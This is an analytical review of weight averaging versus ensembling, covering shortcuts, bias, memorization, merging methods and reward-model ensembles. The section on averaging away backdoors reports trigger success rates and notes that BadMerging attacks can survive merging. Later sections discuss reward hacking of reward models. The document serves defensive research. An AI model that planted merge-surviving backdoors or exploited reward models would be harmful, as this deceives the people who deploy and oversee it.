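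The gap was surprisingly visible with two models, given that the two methods had almost equal accuracy. This may be because reinforcement learning searches for outputs that the reward model overrates, so a few extra errors can matter a lot. Ramé and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that the averaged reward changes less abruptly when the input changes slightly, making training more stable. They base this on the derivation and earlier work, not on measurements of their own reward models.

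Adding the four weaker reward models, for a total of ten, delayed reward hacking but didn't raise the best score. From the table above, we would expect a further gain from ten models only if the extra four were as good as the first six.

### When shared features count four times

Lin and colleagues had published a similar explanation a few months earlier, and the derivation above borrows their simplified network. They compare two models that share some features. Adding the models' weights doubles a shared feature in the first layer and doubles it again in the second, so it counts four times as much as a feature that only one model uses. In a prediction ensemble, the shared feature counts twice as much. For two models, $(k_j/M)^2$ and $k_j/M$ give these same ratios.

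Whether this helps depends on which features the models share. In one simulation, each model used two invariant and three spurious features, and the models shared one of each kind. The weight average was 94.3% accurate and the ensemble 94.0%. The paper's formal result for this case gives the ensemble the higher accuracy, but a direct count of the possible outcomes agrees with the simulation, so the two formulas seem to be swapped. In another simulation, each model used five invariant and 20 spurious features, and the models shared four invariant features but only one spurious feature. The weight average was 99.9% accurate and the ensemble 98.9%.

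The general result extends the theorem from the previous section. Let $b$ be the probability that a spurious feature loses its link to the class, which that section called $p$. Let $n_{vo}$ and $n_{so}$ be the numbers of shared invariant and spurious features. The accuracy of the weight average increases with

$$\frac{(1-b)(n_s + n_s' + 2n_{so}) + n_v + n_v' + 2n_{vo}}{\sqrt{n_s + n_s' + 14n_{so}}}$$

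The ensemble's formula lacks the $2n_{so}$ and $2n_{vo}$ terms in the numerator, and has $2n_{so}$ instead of $14n_{so}$ under the root. Sharing invariant features therefore helps only the weight average, while sharing spurious ones hurts it more than the ensemble. The table applies both formulas to two models with 10 invariant and 20 spurious features each, and $b = 0.9$. Higher values mean higher accuracy.

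| Shared invariant features | Shared spurious features | Ensemble | Weight average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.70 | 3.57 |
| 2 | 1 | 3.70 | 3.84 |
| 5 | 1 | 3.70 | 4.65 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.39 | 3.34 |

In the last row the ensemble is slightly ahead, even though the models share half of their invariant features and only a quarter of their spurious ones. So the weight average doesn't always win when invariant features overlap somewhat more than spurious ones. Lin and colleagues also state a simpler condition for when it wins, but that condition doesn't follow from their formulas and gives the wrong winner in the first and last rows.

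Lin and colleagues conjecture that, on real data, fine-tuned models overlap much more in the invariant features they learn than in the spurious ones, though they note that it is hard to tell which features a real network uses. There are few invariant features, and fine-tuned models seem to learn some of them whatever else they learn. Spurious features are numerous, and each model learns only some of them.

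They tested this indirectly by averaging the weights of pretrained CLIP and a version fine-tuned on ImageNet. On the ImageNet variants, where both models should have learned useful features, the weight average beat the ensemble. On scenes, car models, textures and food, where fine-tuning on ImageNet teaches little that is useful, the weight average did no better than the ensemble. The theory predicts this pattern, but the two groups of datasets differ in other ways. For example, the fine-tuned model is probably worse on the second group, and its confidence may be less appropriate there. The formula of Wortsman and colleagues, which uses the curvature of the loss and the differences between the models' scores, could also predict different winners on the two groups.

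The two explanations agree on the arithmetic, since two models are likely to share a feature with a high $p_j$. But both use the same simplified network, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. They differ mainly in emphasis. Ramé and colleagues present the extra weight on common features as a benefit, while the formulas of Lin and colleagues show that it can also be a disadvantage.

### What happens when the assumptions fail

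The assumption of an empty starting point matters most for fine-tuned models. In the simplified network, a feature that a run doesn't select adds nothing to either layer, but real fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights that already contain many features. Lin and colleagues expand a two-layer network around such weights and show that the two ways of averaging differ almost only in a term that multiplies one layer's updates by the next layer's, which is small when the updates are small.

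In the toy network $f(x) = b \cdot a \cdot x$ from the first section, suppose one model has $a = b = 1.2$ and the other lacks the feature, so $a = b = 0$. The ensemble keeps half of the first model's output and the weight average keeps a quarter, as derived above. If the other model instead still has the pretrained values $a = b = 1$, fine-tuning has added 0.44 to the first model's output, of which the ensemble keeps 0.22 and the weight average 0.21. The two methods therefore give almost the same output for a feature that fine-tuning only strengthens.

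On–off selection is also unrealistic, because networks can use a feature more or less strongly. Let $a_j$ and $c_j$ be the strengths of feature $j$ in the two layers. Repeating the derivation with these strengths gives an expected difference of

$$\text{ensemble} - \text{weight average} = \Big(1 - \frac{1}{M}\Big)\,\text{Cov}(a_j, c_j)$$

With on–off selection, the covariance is $p_j(1-p_j)$, as before. In general, the weight average suppresses features whose strengths in the two layers rise and fall together from run to run, even if the features are not rare. Suppose every run learns the shape of the animal, but half of the runs give it strength 0.5 in both layers and the other half give it 1.5. A large ensemble then gives shape a strength of 1.25, while a large weight average gives it a strength of only 1.

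If the feature vectors are not at right angles, the averaged layers also contain products of different features. Suppose one model uses sand as a cue for "camel", another uses brown fur, and both cues are present. Together, the cues have strength 1 in the ensemble. In the weight average, their strength is 0.5 if their feature vectors are at right angles, but nearly 1 if the network represents sand and brown fur in almost the same way. Similar shortcuts can therefore reinforce each other even if no two models learned the same one.

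The derivation also assumes that a shared feature occupies the same weights in every model. If two models both learn to recognize horns, but in different hidden units, each unit contributes only a quarter of its original effect to the averaged model. The two units together keep half of the effect, while the ensemble keeps all of it. Starting from the same pretrained model makes this mismatch less likely, but averaging could still weaken a valid feature that the models first learn during fine-tuning.

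The runs are also unlikely to be independent, because they share their data and starting weights. If the choices of any two runs have a correlation of 0.5, the ratio in the example cannot exceed 7.1 with any number of models, and two independent runs would already give that ratio.

The extension to $L$ layers needs the most caution. Lin and colleagues used a version of CLIP with 12 transformer blocks. If only these count as layers, a feature that 90% of runs learn would keep $0.9^{12}$, or 28%, of its strength, and one that half the runs learn would almost vanish. But transformers have connections that carry information past a layer unchanged, so a feature need not be learned again in every layer. The exponent is therefore probably much smaller than the number of layers.

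### An easy shortcut is also a common feature

The derivation implies that weight averaging favours features that most runs learn, whether or not they are valid. If a shortcut is easy to learn and works on most of the training data, its $p_j$ will be close to 1, and the weight average can then be worse than the ensemble.

Suppose 98% of runs learn to use the background, and 60% learn each of two valid but harder features. On a picture where the background points to the wrong class, the valid features have a combined strength of 1.2 in the ensemble, against 0.98 for the background, so the ensemble is right. In the weight average, the valid features have a combined strength of 0.72, against 0.96 for the background, so the weight average is wrong.

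Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that if all the reward models rely on length, averaging will probably keep that reliance, and that other methods may be needed, such as training for invariance or retraining the last layer. The failure of weight averages on Colored MNIST fits this objection. The $p^2$ result therefore makes the outcome depend even more on premise 4 of the cancelling argument, that what the models share is what stays valid under shift.

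### Newer comparisons

Other researchers don't appear to have repeated the experiment with swapped labels. Two papers from November 2026 compare weight averages and ensembles in other settings, with mixed results for the theory.

In *BUMP*, Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) trained 100 wide image networks from scratch on CIFAR-10, grouped them into 50 pairs and reordered the hidden units of each pair to match. Single networks were about 95.0% accurate on ordinary test images. Mixing the weights of a pair raised this to 95.2%, mixing their scores raised it to 95.8%, and doing both raised it to 95.85%. Kiss and colleagues conclude that mixing weights does more than approximate ensembling. They didn't test shifted data, where the advantage of weight averages should appear, and their networks didn't share a pretrained model.

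One of their analyses bears more directly on shared features. Moving each network's weights 10% of the way toward its partner's corrected about 60 of the 10,000 test images. The partner had classified about 41 of those 60 correctly, and an unrelated third network got 39 right. Moving toward random weights didn't help. The gain therefore seems to come from something trained networks have in common rather than from anything specific to the partner, which loosely fits the idea that averaging weights favours shared features.

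*Altair-Nidhogg* combines four specialist versions of a small decision model, each fine-tuned with one extra kind of training data, and measures how much of each specialist's added skill survives. The weight average kept 52% of the gains (95% interval 38 to 64). The comparable ensemble, which in effect averages raw scores, kept 36% (21 to 49), and averaging probabilities kept 28% (10 to 40). These results differ from the simplified network, where the weight average should lose more of each skill because a feature found in only one of four models has a strength of 1/16 in a weight average and 1/4 in an ensemble.

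The result gives no sign that weight averaging suppresses rare features more strongly, which is the central prediction of the $p^2$ account. It does not clearly refute that account, though, because the intervals overlap, the data is synthetic, and a gain in accuracy need not be proportional to the strength of a feature. The specialists' updates were also fairly similar, with an average cosine of 0.45, so a skill may not have been confined to one model.

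The weight average had no clear advantage under distribution shift either. On customer tickets that mixed two languages, it was 95.5% accurate. An ensemble that also included the plain fine-tuned model was 96.2% accurate, a difference of one ticket in 156.

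## Tests on models with known shortcuts, biases and domains

To test whether averaging removes what only one model has learned, researchers can plant something different in each model, average the weights and check what remains. Zaman and colleagues did this with shortcuts, social biases and memorized text. Others have run similar tests with image models and backdoors, or have trained one model per domain and merged them for a new domain.

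### Planted shortcuts in film reviews

Zaman and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to judge whether sentences from film reviews are positive or negative. They added meaningless tokens to its vocabulary, here called 0 and 1, and wrote seven rules that link the tokens to the label:

- **Single token:** 0 means "negative" and 1 means "positive".
- **Token in context:** the same, but only if a third token is also present.
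- **Ordered pair:** 0 before 1 means "negative", and 1 before 0 means "positive".
- **Last token:** whichever token comes last decides.
- **More than:** whichever token appears more often decides.
- **OR:** two tokens mean "positive" unless both are 0.
- **AND:** two tokens mean "negative" unless both are 1.

Each model learned one rule along with the real task. In about a sixth of its training data, the rule set the label regardless of the review's content. The rest of the data kept its true labels, but a quarter of those sentences had a random token inserted. Training continued until the model was more than 95% accurate on new sentences labelled by the rule. A model that ignored the tokens would get about half of those right.

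Zaman and colleagues then moved the weights step by step from the "ordered pair" model to the "token in context" model. Accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed high throughout, but both shortcuts stopped working around the midpoint. When they averaged six models with six different rules, accuracy on nearly every rule fell to about chance, while accuracy on ordinary reviews was significantly higher than for the individual models. But one model trained on the pooled data of all six kept most of the shortcuts.

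As a control, they trained two models that shared the "token in context" rule and gave each a second rule of its own. Averaging kept the shared rule, with a small drop in accuracy, and lost the other two, so it doesn't erase every artificial rule.

Another pair shows that two models can give the same answers without sharing a skill. The "single token" model also passes the "token in context" test perfectly, because its rule covers those cases. Yet mixing the two models lowered accuracy on that test. They had learned different mechanisms for the same answers, and mixing left neither intact. The same could happen to a valid feature that two models detect in different ways.

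One reason these results don't prove that averaging deletes unshared features is that some of the rules contradict each other. If 0 comes before 1, "ordered pair" gives "negative" and "last token" gives "positive". OR and AND disagree whenever both tokens appear. The average included six of the seven rules, so it contained at least one of these opposed pairs, and part of the loss may come from opposed rules cancelling each other out.

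Second, as in the earlier cow-on-sand example, a weakened feature can look like a deleted one. A rule-labelled sentence might be a glowing review that contains token 0, and its text could outweigh a shortcut reduced to one sixth of its original strength. Testing the averaged model on neutral sentences would show whether any of the shortcut remained.

### The same test with images

Hess, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2025), in *Forgetting of task-specific knowledge in model merging-based continual learning*, repeated the experiment with a small image network. They trained it on CIFAR-100 and then fine-tuned copies on images with a patch that revealed the class. The patch was coloured and in the top left corner for one copy, and grey noise in the bottom right for another. Half the training images had no patch, so that the models would keep using the picture itself.

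The table shows accuracy (%) as the weights move from the first model to the second. In the third column, both models had learned the coloured patch.

| Share of the second model | Coloured patch, learned by first model only | Coloured patch, learned by both | No patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.6 | 98.5 | 60.9 |
| 0.2 | 90.3 | 97.7 | 60.9 |
| 0.3 | 79.0 | 97.2 | 60.9 |
| 0.5 | 65.0 | 96.7 | 60.9 |
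| 1 | 59.4 | 98.5 | 60.8 |

Averaging reduces the effect of the unshared cue by more than it shrinks the cue's weights. The patch adds about 38 points to accuracy in the first model but only 4 in the equal average, so halving the update removed roughly nine tenths of the benefit. Either a threshold or the multiplication of weights across layers could cause such a steep loss.

When the second model was trained from the first instead of from the original network, more of the cue remained at the midpoint (79.7%). Accuracy without a patch also rose to 62.7% partway along the line between the two models, higher than either model's own accuracy.

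Hess and colleagues always matched the patch to the right class, so their experiment measures the effect of losing a helpful cue but doesn't show whether the averaged model would resist a misleading one.

### Age and gender bias

Zaman and colleagues also tested averaging on biases closer to those in real data. They fine-tuned two BERT models to classify tweets as positive or negative. In one training set, men had written 80% of the positive tweets and 20% of the negative ones, with young and old authors balanced. In the other, young authors had written the same shares, with men and women balanced.

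They measured bias as two gaps between two groups of authors. The prediction gap is the difference in how often the model predicts each label, summed over the labels. The accuracy gap is the difference in how often the model correctly recognizes each label, combined over the labels as a root mean square. Zero is ideal for both.

| Model | Age: prediction gap | Age: accuracy gap | Gender: prediction gap | Gender: accuracy gap |
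|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with that bias | 0.185 | 0.088 | 0.122 | 0.081 |
| Mixture of the two models | 0.063 | 0.028 | 0.047 | 0.043 |
| One model, pooled data | 0.099 | 0.045 | 0.033 | 0.038 |

The reductions ranged from 47% for the gender accuracy gap to 68% for the age accuracy gap. The mixtures were about half a point less accurate than the biased models, but they beat two standard methods for removing an attribute from a model's internal representations.

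However, the mixture results in the table come from two different mixtures. The age-biased model had a weight of 0.3 in the mixture tested for age bias and 0.4 in the one tested for gender bias. Zaman and colleagues chose these weights to keep the tested bias low, which requires knowing the writers' ages and genders. An equal average might do less well.

Pooling the data worked better here than it had with the planted tokens. It gave less gender bias than the mixture, and its accuracy was more than two points higher, at 89.4%. This is because pooling also dilutes this kind of bias. If the two sets are equally large, men write 65% of the positive tweets in the pooled set, halfway between 80% and 50%. But after pooling, a planted token can still predict the label perfectly wherever its rule applies.

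### Memorized articles

The memorization experiment is the best evidence that averaging weakens what only one model has learned. Zaman and colleagues fine-tuned copies of GPT-2, an early language model, on 3,000 news texts each, 1,000 of which were the same for every copy. The models trained for ten passes, long enough to memorize much of the text.

The memorization score compares a model with the original GPT-2. A score below 1 means the text has become more predictable to the model. Validation perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts new articles, and was 23.5 for the original GPT-2.

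The last two columns, calculated from the others, show how much better a model predicts its training articles than new ones. This difference is measured on a logarithmic scale and given as a percentage of the difference for a single model.

| Models averaged | Score, articles one model saw | Score, articles all saw | Validation perplexity | Advantage left, one model's articles | Advantage left, shared articles |
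|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 35.5 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 31.6 | 53% | 91% |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 30.6 | 36% | 88% |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 30.2 | 27% | 87% |

The share of the advantage that remains on unshared articles is close to the 50%, 33% and 25% that pure dilution would leave. Articles that every model saw stay almost fully memorized. A continuous score like this one shows the remaining advantage, which a test that only marks answers right or wrong can miss.

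This limits averaging as a way to protect privacy, a use that Zaman and colleagues suggest. They note that an averaged model still shows more memorization of its members' training data than of text it was not trained on. A single model trained on the pooled data of all four memorized more (a score of 0.35) but predicted new articles better (a perplexity of 25.8). With the total amount of data fixed, splitting it among more models reduced memorization further but made the averaged model worse at predicting new articles.

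### Which weights carry a shortcut?

To explain why shared skills survive, Zaman and colleagues compared the weights that matter for each skill. Fisher information measures how strongly a small change in a weight affects the model's predictions. They computed it for every weight, scaled the values to sum to 1, and took the overlap between two models, which is

$$\sum_i \sqrt{F_1(i)\,F_2(i)}$$

where $F_1(i)$ and $F_2(i)$ are the scaled values for weight $i$. The overlap is 1 if the two models rely on the same weights to the same degree, and 0 if they rely on entirely different ones.

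For the real task, the overlap was 0.81 in one pair of models and 0.77 in another. For the shortcuts, which differed within each pair, it was 0.69 and 0.68. The shortcuts were isolated by using sentences whose tokens pointed to the opposite of the true label.

The difference is in the expected direction, but it is modest and comes from two pairs. An overlap of nearly 0.7 also means that the shortcuts largely depend on the same weights. Two different shortcuts could still change those weights in unrelated directions, which is all the cancelling argument requires, but the measure ignores direction, so it can't be used to test this.

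### Averaging away a backdoor

A backdoor is a shortcut that an attacker plants on purpose. The model behaves normally until a trigger appears in the input, and then gives the answer the attacker chose. *Here's a Free Lunch* (Arora, He and colleagues, 2024) proposed weight averaging as a defence that needs neither the training data nor knowledge of the trigger.

In one test, five BERT models trained on film reviews each had a different kind of backdoor. On average, the triggers worked 95.0% of the time. Averaging the five models with one clean model lowered this to 23.1%, close to the 18.4% of trigger inputs that the clean model misclassified as the attacker wanted. Accuracy on ordinary reviews didn't fall. Without the clean model, the rate was only slightly higher, at 25.5%. Averaging five compromised models can therefore remove most of the backdoors' effect, provided that their triggers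 differ.

Arora and colleagues also averaged each backdoored model with clean models trained on other kinds of review. The table shows the mean success rate across the five backdoors and all the combinations of models they tried.

| Clean partners | Weight of the backdoored model | Trigger success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 95.0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 72.3 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 39.1 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 25.6 |

Merging a backdoored model with just one other model often isn't enough to remove the backdoor. When the other model was trained on one set of film reviews, two of the backdoors still worked more than 99% of the time. A model trained on Amazon product reviews lowered one of these to 23.9%. *Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models* (2024) similarly found that a backdoor can carry over into a merge of two models, much as ordinary abilities do.

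The defence also weakens if the backdoored model has trained for longer than its partner. When the backdoored model trained for nine passes and its partner for three, the trigger still worked 67.3% of the time. We would expect this if longer training makes the environment-specific component larger.

The backdoors in these tests were not designed to survive averaging. *BadMerging* (2024) showed that an attacker who contributes one model to a merge can build a backdoor that survives the merge. People who merge models from public repositories therefore can't rely on averaging alone to remove backdoors.

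### One model per domain

Tests on real domains are closer to the intended use but less controlled, because nobody knows exactly which features each model has learned. Chaves and colleagues used eight image datasets, including PACS, DomainNet, Terra Incognita and two medical collections. For each dataset, they fine-tuned one CLIP model per domain, merged all but one of the models, and tested the result on the domain left out.

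Their method, SCORE, works on one layer at a time:

1. Break each model's update into directions, ordered by strength, and keep the strongest $1/D$ of them, where $D$ is the number of models.
2. Combine the kept directions of all the models into one shared set of axes at right angles to each other.
3. Rewrite every update in terms of these axes as a table of numbers. The diagonal shows how strongly the model uses each shared direction, and the other entries show how it links one direction to another.
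4. Keep the diagonal, and set any other entry to zero if it is unusually far from the average of those entries.
5. Add up the tables, convert the sum back into weights and add it to the pretrained model.

The next table shows average accuracy (%) on the unseen domains. TIES is an older merging method, explained below.

| Method | Small CLIP model | Large CLIP model |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 55.6 | 64.5 |
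| Sum of the updates | 42.5 | 53.9 |
| Prediction ensemble | 64.6 | 71.8 |
| TIES | 64.8 | 72.5 |
| SCORE | 65.7 | 73.0 |
| Model trained on the target domain | 78.6 | 84.3 |

Merging clearly helped with unfamiliar domains, with most of the gain on data where the pretrained model was weak. SCORE raised the small model's accuracy from 22.7% to 46.9% on Terra Incognita, but it raised accuracy on PACS only from 94.9% to 95.7%.

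Chaves and colleagues didn't test a plain weight average, so we don't know how much SCORE gains over one. Their simplest baseline adds the updates at full strength instead of averaging them. With five source domains, that moves the weights five times as far from the pretrained model as the average would. SCORE beat this baseline, which was only 5.4% accurate on DomainNet. The nearest substitute for a plain average is the prediction ensemble, which SCORE beat by 1.1 and 1.2 points in the table.

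Morandi, Moussadek and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Zero-Shot Generalization for Open-Vocabulary Action Recognition via Task Arithmetic*, ran a similar test on videos. They merged models fine-tuned on three datasets and tested the result on a fourth. With the smaller of their two models, adding scaled updates raised accuracy by 2.5 points on sports and everyday actions, 1.3 points on film clips and 5.2 points on scenes of violence, but made no difference on a large collection of YouTube clips. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the scale of the update using labelled data from the target dataset.

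### Is the overlap agreement or conflict?

Chaves and colleagues interpreted the high overlap between updates from different domains as a sign of conflict, and designed SCORE to reduce that conflict. The shared component could also produce such an overlap.

Their measure gives the share of one layer's update $\Delta_i$ that lies in the main output directions of another model's update $\Delta_j$:

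$$\text{overlap}(\Delta_i, \Delta_j) = \frac{\|U_j U_j^\top \Delta_i\|}{\|\Delta_i\|}$$

The columns of $U_j$ are the strongest output directions of $\Delta_j$, just enough of them to reproduce $\Delta_j$ with a small error. The result lies between 0 and 1 and is averaged over the layers.

A simple case shows what the measure leaves out. Suppose the first model's update is $uv^\top$, where $u$ and $v$ have length 1. The update makes the layer add $u$ to its output when feature $v$ is in the input. Let $w$ be a feature at right angles to $v$.

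| Second model's update | Overlap | Inner product | What the average contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| $uv^\top$ (same change) | 1 | 1 | The change at full strength |
| $-uv^\top$ (opposite change) | 1 | −1 | Nothing |
| $uw^\top$ (same output, different feature) | 1 | 0 | Both changes at half strength |

The overlap is 1 in all three cases, although the first is perfect agreement, the second perfect conflict and the third the independence assumed in premise 2. Chaves and colleagues' second measure, the angles between subspaces, doesn't depend on signs either.

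The failure of the summed updates fits the agreement reading at least as well. If $M$ updates share a component $s$, their sum contains $Ms$, so a large shared component makes the sum overshoot badly even when the updates don't conflict. SCORE's trimming may help partly because it makes the sum smaller. When Chaves and colleagues skipped the trimming, accuracy fell from 65.7% to 7.6%, but they didn't check whether dividing the untrimmed sum by $M$ would have worked too.

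Inner products between whole updates would help decide the question. If the environment-specific components are unrelated to each other and to $s$, the inner product of any two updates should be about $\|s\|^2$, so all pairs of domains should give similar values. If sketches and quick drawings gave a much higher value than sketches and photographs, some domains would share features that others lack, and premise 2 would fail. Negative values would suggest real conflict.

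This still wouldn't show that the shared component is valid under shift. To test that, researchers could estimate $s$ from some domains, strengthen and weaken it in the merged model, and measure accuracy on a domain not used in the estimate.

In *USA*, Zhong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) do link overlap to harm in language models. They trained agents separately on mathematics, science and code, then merged them in pairs. Merging the code and mathematics models improved both skills. Merging the mathematics and science models made both skills worse than in the single-domain models, both with plain averaging and with three other methods. In that pair, the two models had changed many of the same weights by similar amounts. But this measure of overlap also ignores signs, and the evidence comes from very few pairs. The study also tested the merged models on their own domains, where losing part of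 a model's own update directly hurts performance.

### Classifiers trained in separate environments

Teney and colleagues averaged classifiers trained in environments chosen to have different biases, which comes closest to the method the cancelling argument suggests. Their ablations show that averaging alone did not produce their gains in visual question answering under distribution shift.

| Training method | Ordinary data (%) | Shifted data (%) |
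|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 54.7 | 43.3 |
| Random environments, with penalty | 53.3 | 43.5 |
| Environments by question type, with penalty | 53.9 | 47.6 |
| No penalty | 40.8 | 39.1 |

Without the penalty on differences between the classifiers' weights, the averaged classifier did worse than standard training on both kinds of data. This is probably because each environment contained only some types of question. A classifier trained on few sports questions learns little about answering them, so including it in the average weakens what the other classifiers learned. Using separate environments makes the spurious features differ between classifiers, but it can also have this effect on the useful features.

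The gain from well-chosen environments also adds to the gain from ensembling. In a separate comparison on shifted data, standard training scored 44.0% and an ensemble of four such models scored 46.4%. One model trained with Teney and colleagues' method scored 47.2%, and an ensemble of four scored 49.2%. If the method only reduced variation between runs, we would expect ensembling to add less.

### Useful knowledge is diluted too

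Averaging models can remove knowledge that only one of them has, whether it is a shortcut or a skill. Zaman and colleagues present this loss as a benefit, but Hess and colleagues point out that it is a serious problem for anyone who wants a model to accumulate skills.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the loss in *Merging Smarter, Generalizing Better*, where they merged eight CLIP models, each fine-tuned on a different task, such as recognizing cars, digits or satellite images. On their own tasks, the specialists averaged 90.5%, compared with 48.0% for the pretrained model. The plain average of all eight scored 65.8%, keeping about 42% of the specialists' gain. Averaging shrinks each model's update to one eighth of its size, but the gain shrank less, perhaps because the tasks share some skills or because a weakened skill can still produce the right answer.

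Merging does the most damage on rare and difficult examples. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) found that more than half of the training examples that the original models got right and the merged model got wrong were among the hardest 30%. Yet removing even the hardest 1% of examples before training made the merged model worse. Some of what a model memorizes about unusual cases is therefore useful, so we can't assume that averaging removes only noise.

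### Trimming updates and resolving sign conflicts

Several merging methods are designed to prevent this loss. TIES first keeps only the largest changes in each model, for instance the top 20%. For each weight, it then finds the dominant sign across the models and averages only the changes with that sign.

Suppose one of four models changes a weight by 0.8 and the others leave it unchanged. A plain average reduces the change to 0.2, but TIES keeps it at 0.8 because it averages only the models that changed the weight. If three models change a weight by 0.8, 0.6 and −0.2, and none of these changes is small enough to be trimmed, the plain average is 0.4, while TIES drops the −0.2 and gives 0.7. TIES therefore removes changes that go against the dominant direction and prevents unopposed changes from being diluted, whether they encode a skill or a shortcut. Users then multiply the whole update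 by a scale they choose.

Zhang and colleagues' results show the resulting trade-off. The last column is average accuracy on 13 image datasets that none of the specialists was trained on.

| Model | The eight tasks (%) | Other datasets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 48.0 | 61.5 |
| Single specialists | 90.5 | 49.7 |
| Plain average | 65.8 | 61.3 |
| Sum of updates, scaled by 0.3 | 69.1 | 51.3 |
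| TIES | 72.9 | 58.0 |
| TIES with common layers restored | 72.7 | 61.3 |

TIES kept more of the specialists' skills than the plain average, but lost 3.3 points on the other datasets. For the last row, Zhang and colleagues compared the updates layer by layer and restored the pretrained weights in the layers where the updates were most alike. This recovered the lost accuracy while barely reducing accuracy on the eight tasks.

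Their reasoning is the opposite of premise 4, because they treat changes common to all the models as redundant and changes unique to one model as valuable. Both views can be right, depending on the task. Models trained on cars and digits have no common task, so what their updates share may be a side effect of fine-tuning, but models trained to recognize the same animals in different countries should share the features that identify those animals.

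*MergeBench* (2025), which compared merging methods for language models, found that scaling down and trimming the fine-tuning updates preserved more of the original model's knowledge. DARE, which drops changes at random instead of dropping the smallest, preserved less.

The more elaborate merging methods had no clear advantage over plain averaging at removing planted backdoors. When Arora and colleagues merged models trained on the same reviews, the triggers worked 22.8% of the time with TIES and 23.1% with a plain average. When the clean models were trained on other kinds of review, TIES removed the backdoors less well than the plain average.

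## Errors that all the models share

When Zaman and colleagues averaged two models that had both learned the same planted rule, the averaged model kept the rule almost intact. Averaging likewise keeps any mistake that all the models make. In the variance account, these shared mistakes limit how far averaging can reduce error, and they are why averaging 20 models on Colored MNIST did no better than using one.

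### Where shared errors come from

Models fine-tuned for the same task usually share their pretrained weights and training data. They also share a training method that tends to pick up simple, strong features before subtle ones, which is called simplicity bias. A small linear model shows how each of the three can produce a shared error.

Let the label $y$ be +1 for "cow" and −1 for "camel", and let a model's score be $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. In every training picture, the background feature is $x_1 = 3y$ and the animal's shape is $x_2 = y$, so the background gives the stronger signal. Any weights with $3w_1 + w_2 = 1$ make the score equal $y$ on every training picture, so the training data doesn't determine how much each feature should count.

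Gradient descent on the squared error determines which weights the model learns. Every example moves the weights along the same direction, $(3, 1)$, so a run that starts at $(0, 0)$ ends at $(0.3, 0.1)$, whatever the order of the data. For a cow on grass, the background adds 0.9 to the score and the shape adds 0.1. For a cow on sand, the score is $-0.9 + 0.1 = -0.8$, so the model answers "camel". Every run from this start ends at the same weights, so averaging the runs gives those weights again.

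Now suppose pretraining has taught the model something about shape, so the runs start at $(0, 0.5)$. Fine-tuning on the same data moves them to $(0.15, 0.55)$, and the cow on sand scores $-0.45 + 0.55 = 0.1$, which is correct. Fine-tuning never changes the part of the starting weights perpendicular to $(3, 1)$, so every run inherits that part from the pretrained model, whether it helps or hurts.

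Runs of a deep network differ more than in this example, but it shows a problem for weight averaging. Starting from the same pretrained model is usually what makes it possible to average the weights, but it also gives every model the same errors. Models pretrained separately should share fewer errors, but a plain average of their weights usually fails.

### Reward models that differ only in their seed

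Reward models are a good place to look for shared errors, because reward hacking (also called over-optimization) exposes the outputs that they overrate.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model of 7 billion parameters. It labelled the training data and also measured the true quality of the results. They then fine-tuned five much smaller reward models from one pretrained model, using the same data and different seeds, and combined their scores in three ways:

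- the mean
- the lowest score
- the mean minus a multiple of the variance between the models

Suppose four models give a bad output a score of 2 and the fifth gives it 7, while all five give a good output 2.5. The bad output ranks higher by mean score, 3 to 2.5. The good output ranks higher by lowest score, 2.5 to 2, and by the mean minus half the variance, 2.5 to 1. But if all five models give the bad output a 7, it ranks higher under all three rules.

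In one test, a language model wrote up to 12,500 responses to each prompt, and an ensemble of reward models picked the one it scored highest. All three rules for combining the reward models' scores raised the gold score, by up to about 30% over single reward models and by up to about 75% when Coste and colleagues had flipped 25% of the training labels. With flipped labels, the plain mean still led to over-optimization, while the two cautious rules did not.

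In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules also needed a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. A weight of 0.01 was enough to prevent over-optimization, while a single reward model needed 0.2, which noticeably lowered final quality.

This set-up favours ensembles because randomly flipped labels are the kind of error on which runs can differ. The gold model also defines true quality, so any bias it has counts as correct. If it scores long answers too highly and all five reward models learn to do the same, those scores are not counted as errors.

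### Different pretraining seeds

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) varied the pretraining as well. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch, changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times, giving 25 reward models for each task and model size. Two of the three tasks used human preferences, one for summaries of Reddit posts and one for helpful dialogue.

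On ordinary test data the 25 models were almost equally accurate. The largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy on summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They disagreed much more about outputs that one of them had selected. When one model picked the summary it rated highest out of 64, it gave its choice an average score of 2.88. Models with the same pretraining gave that choice 2.63, and models with different pretraining gave it 2.35. Models that start from the same pretrained model therefore share some of their overestimates.

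The next table compares single reward models with ensembles that average the scores of five. It shows how often a larger reward model scored the selected output higher than one from the original language model.

| Task and size of reward models | Single (%) | Five fine-tuning seeds (%) | Five pretraining seeds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million parameters | 68.5 | 70.0 | 72.1 |
| Summaries, 770 million | 79.2 | 81.4 | 85.0 |
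| Summaries, 3 billion | 85.3 | 87.3 | 90.0 |
| Dialogue, 3 billion | 77.9 | 80.5 | 81.6 |

The larger reward model learned from the same preference data, so it may share some of the errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison for the largest models using PaLM 2 instead, which had not seen that data. Both kinds of ensemble again beat single models, but the advantage of different pretraining was significant only for summaries.

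The gap can be much wider in reinforcement learning. For dialogue, with the smallest reward models and a weak penalty for moving away from the original model, the final score was −0.35 with a single reward model, 0.04 with an ensemble from different fine-tuning seeds and 1.22 with an ensemble from different pretraining seeds. With a penalty four times as strong, all three scored between 1.4 and 1.5.

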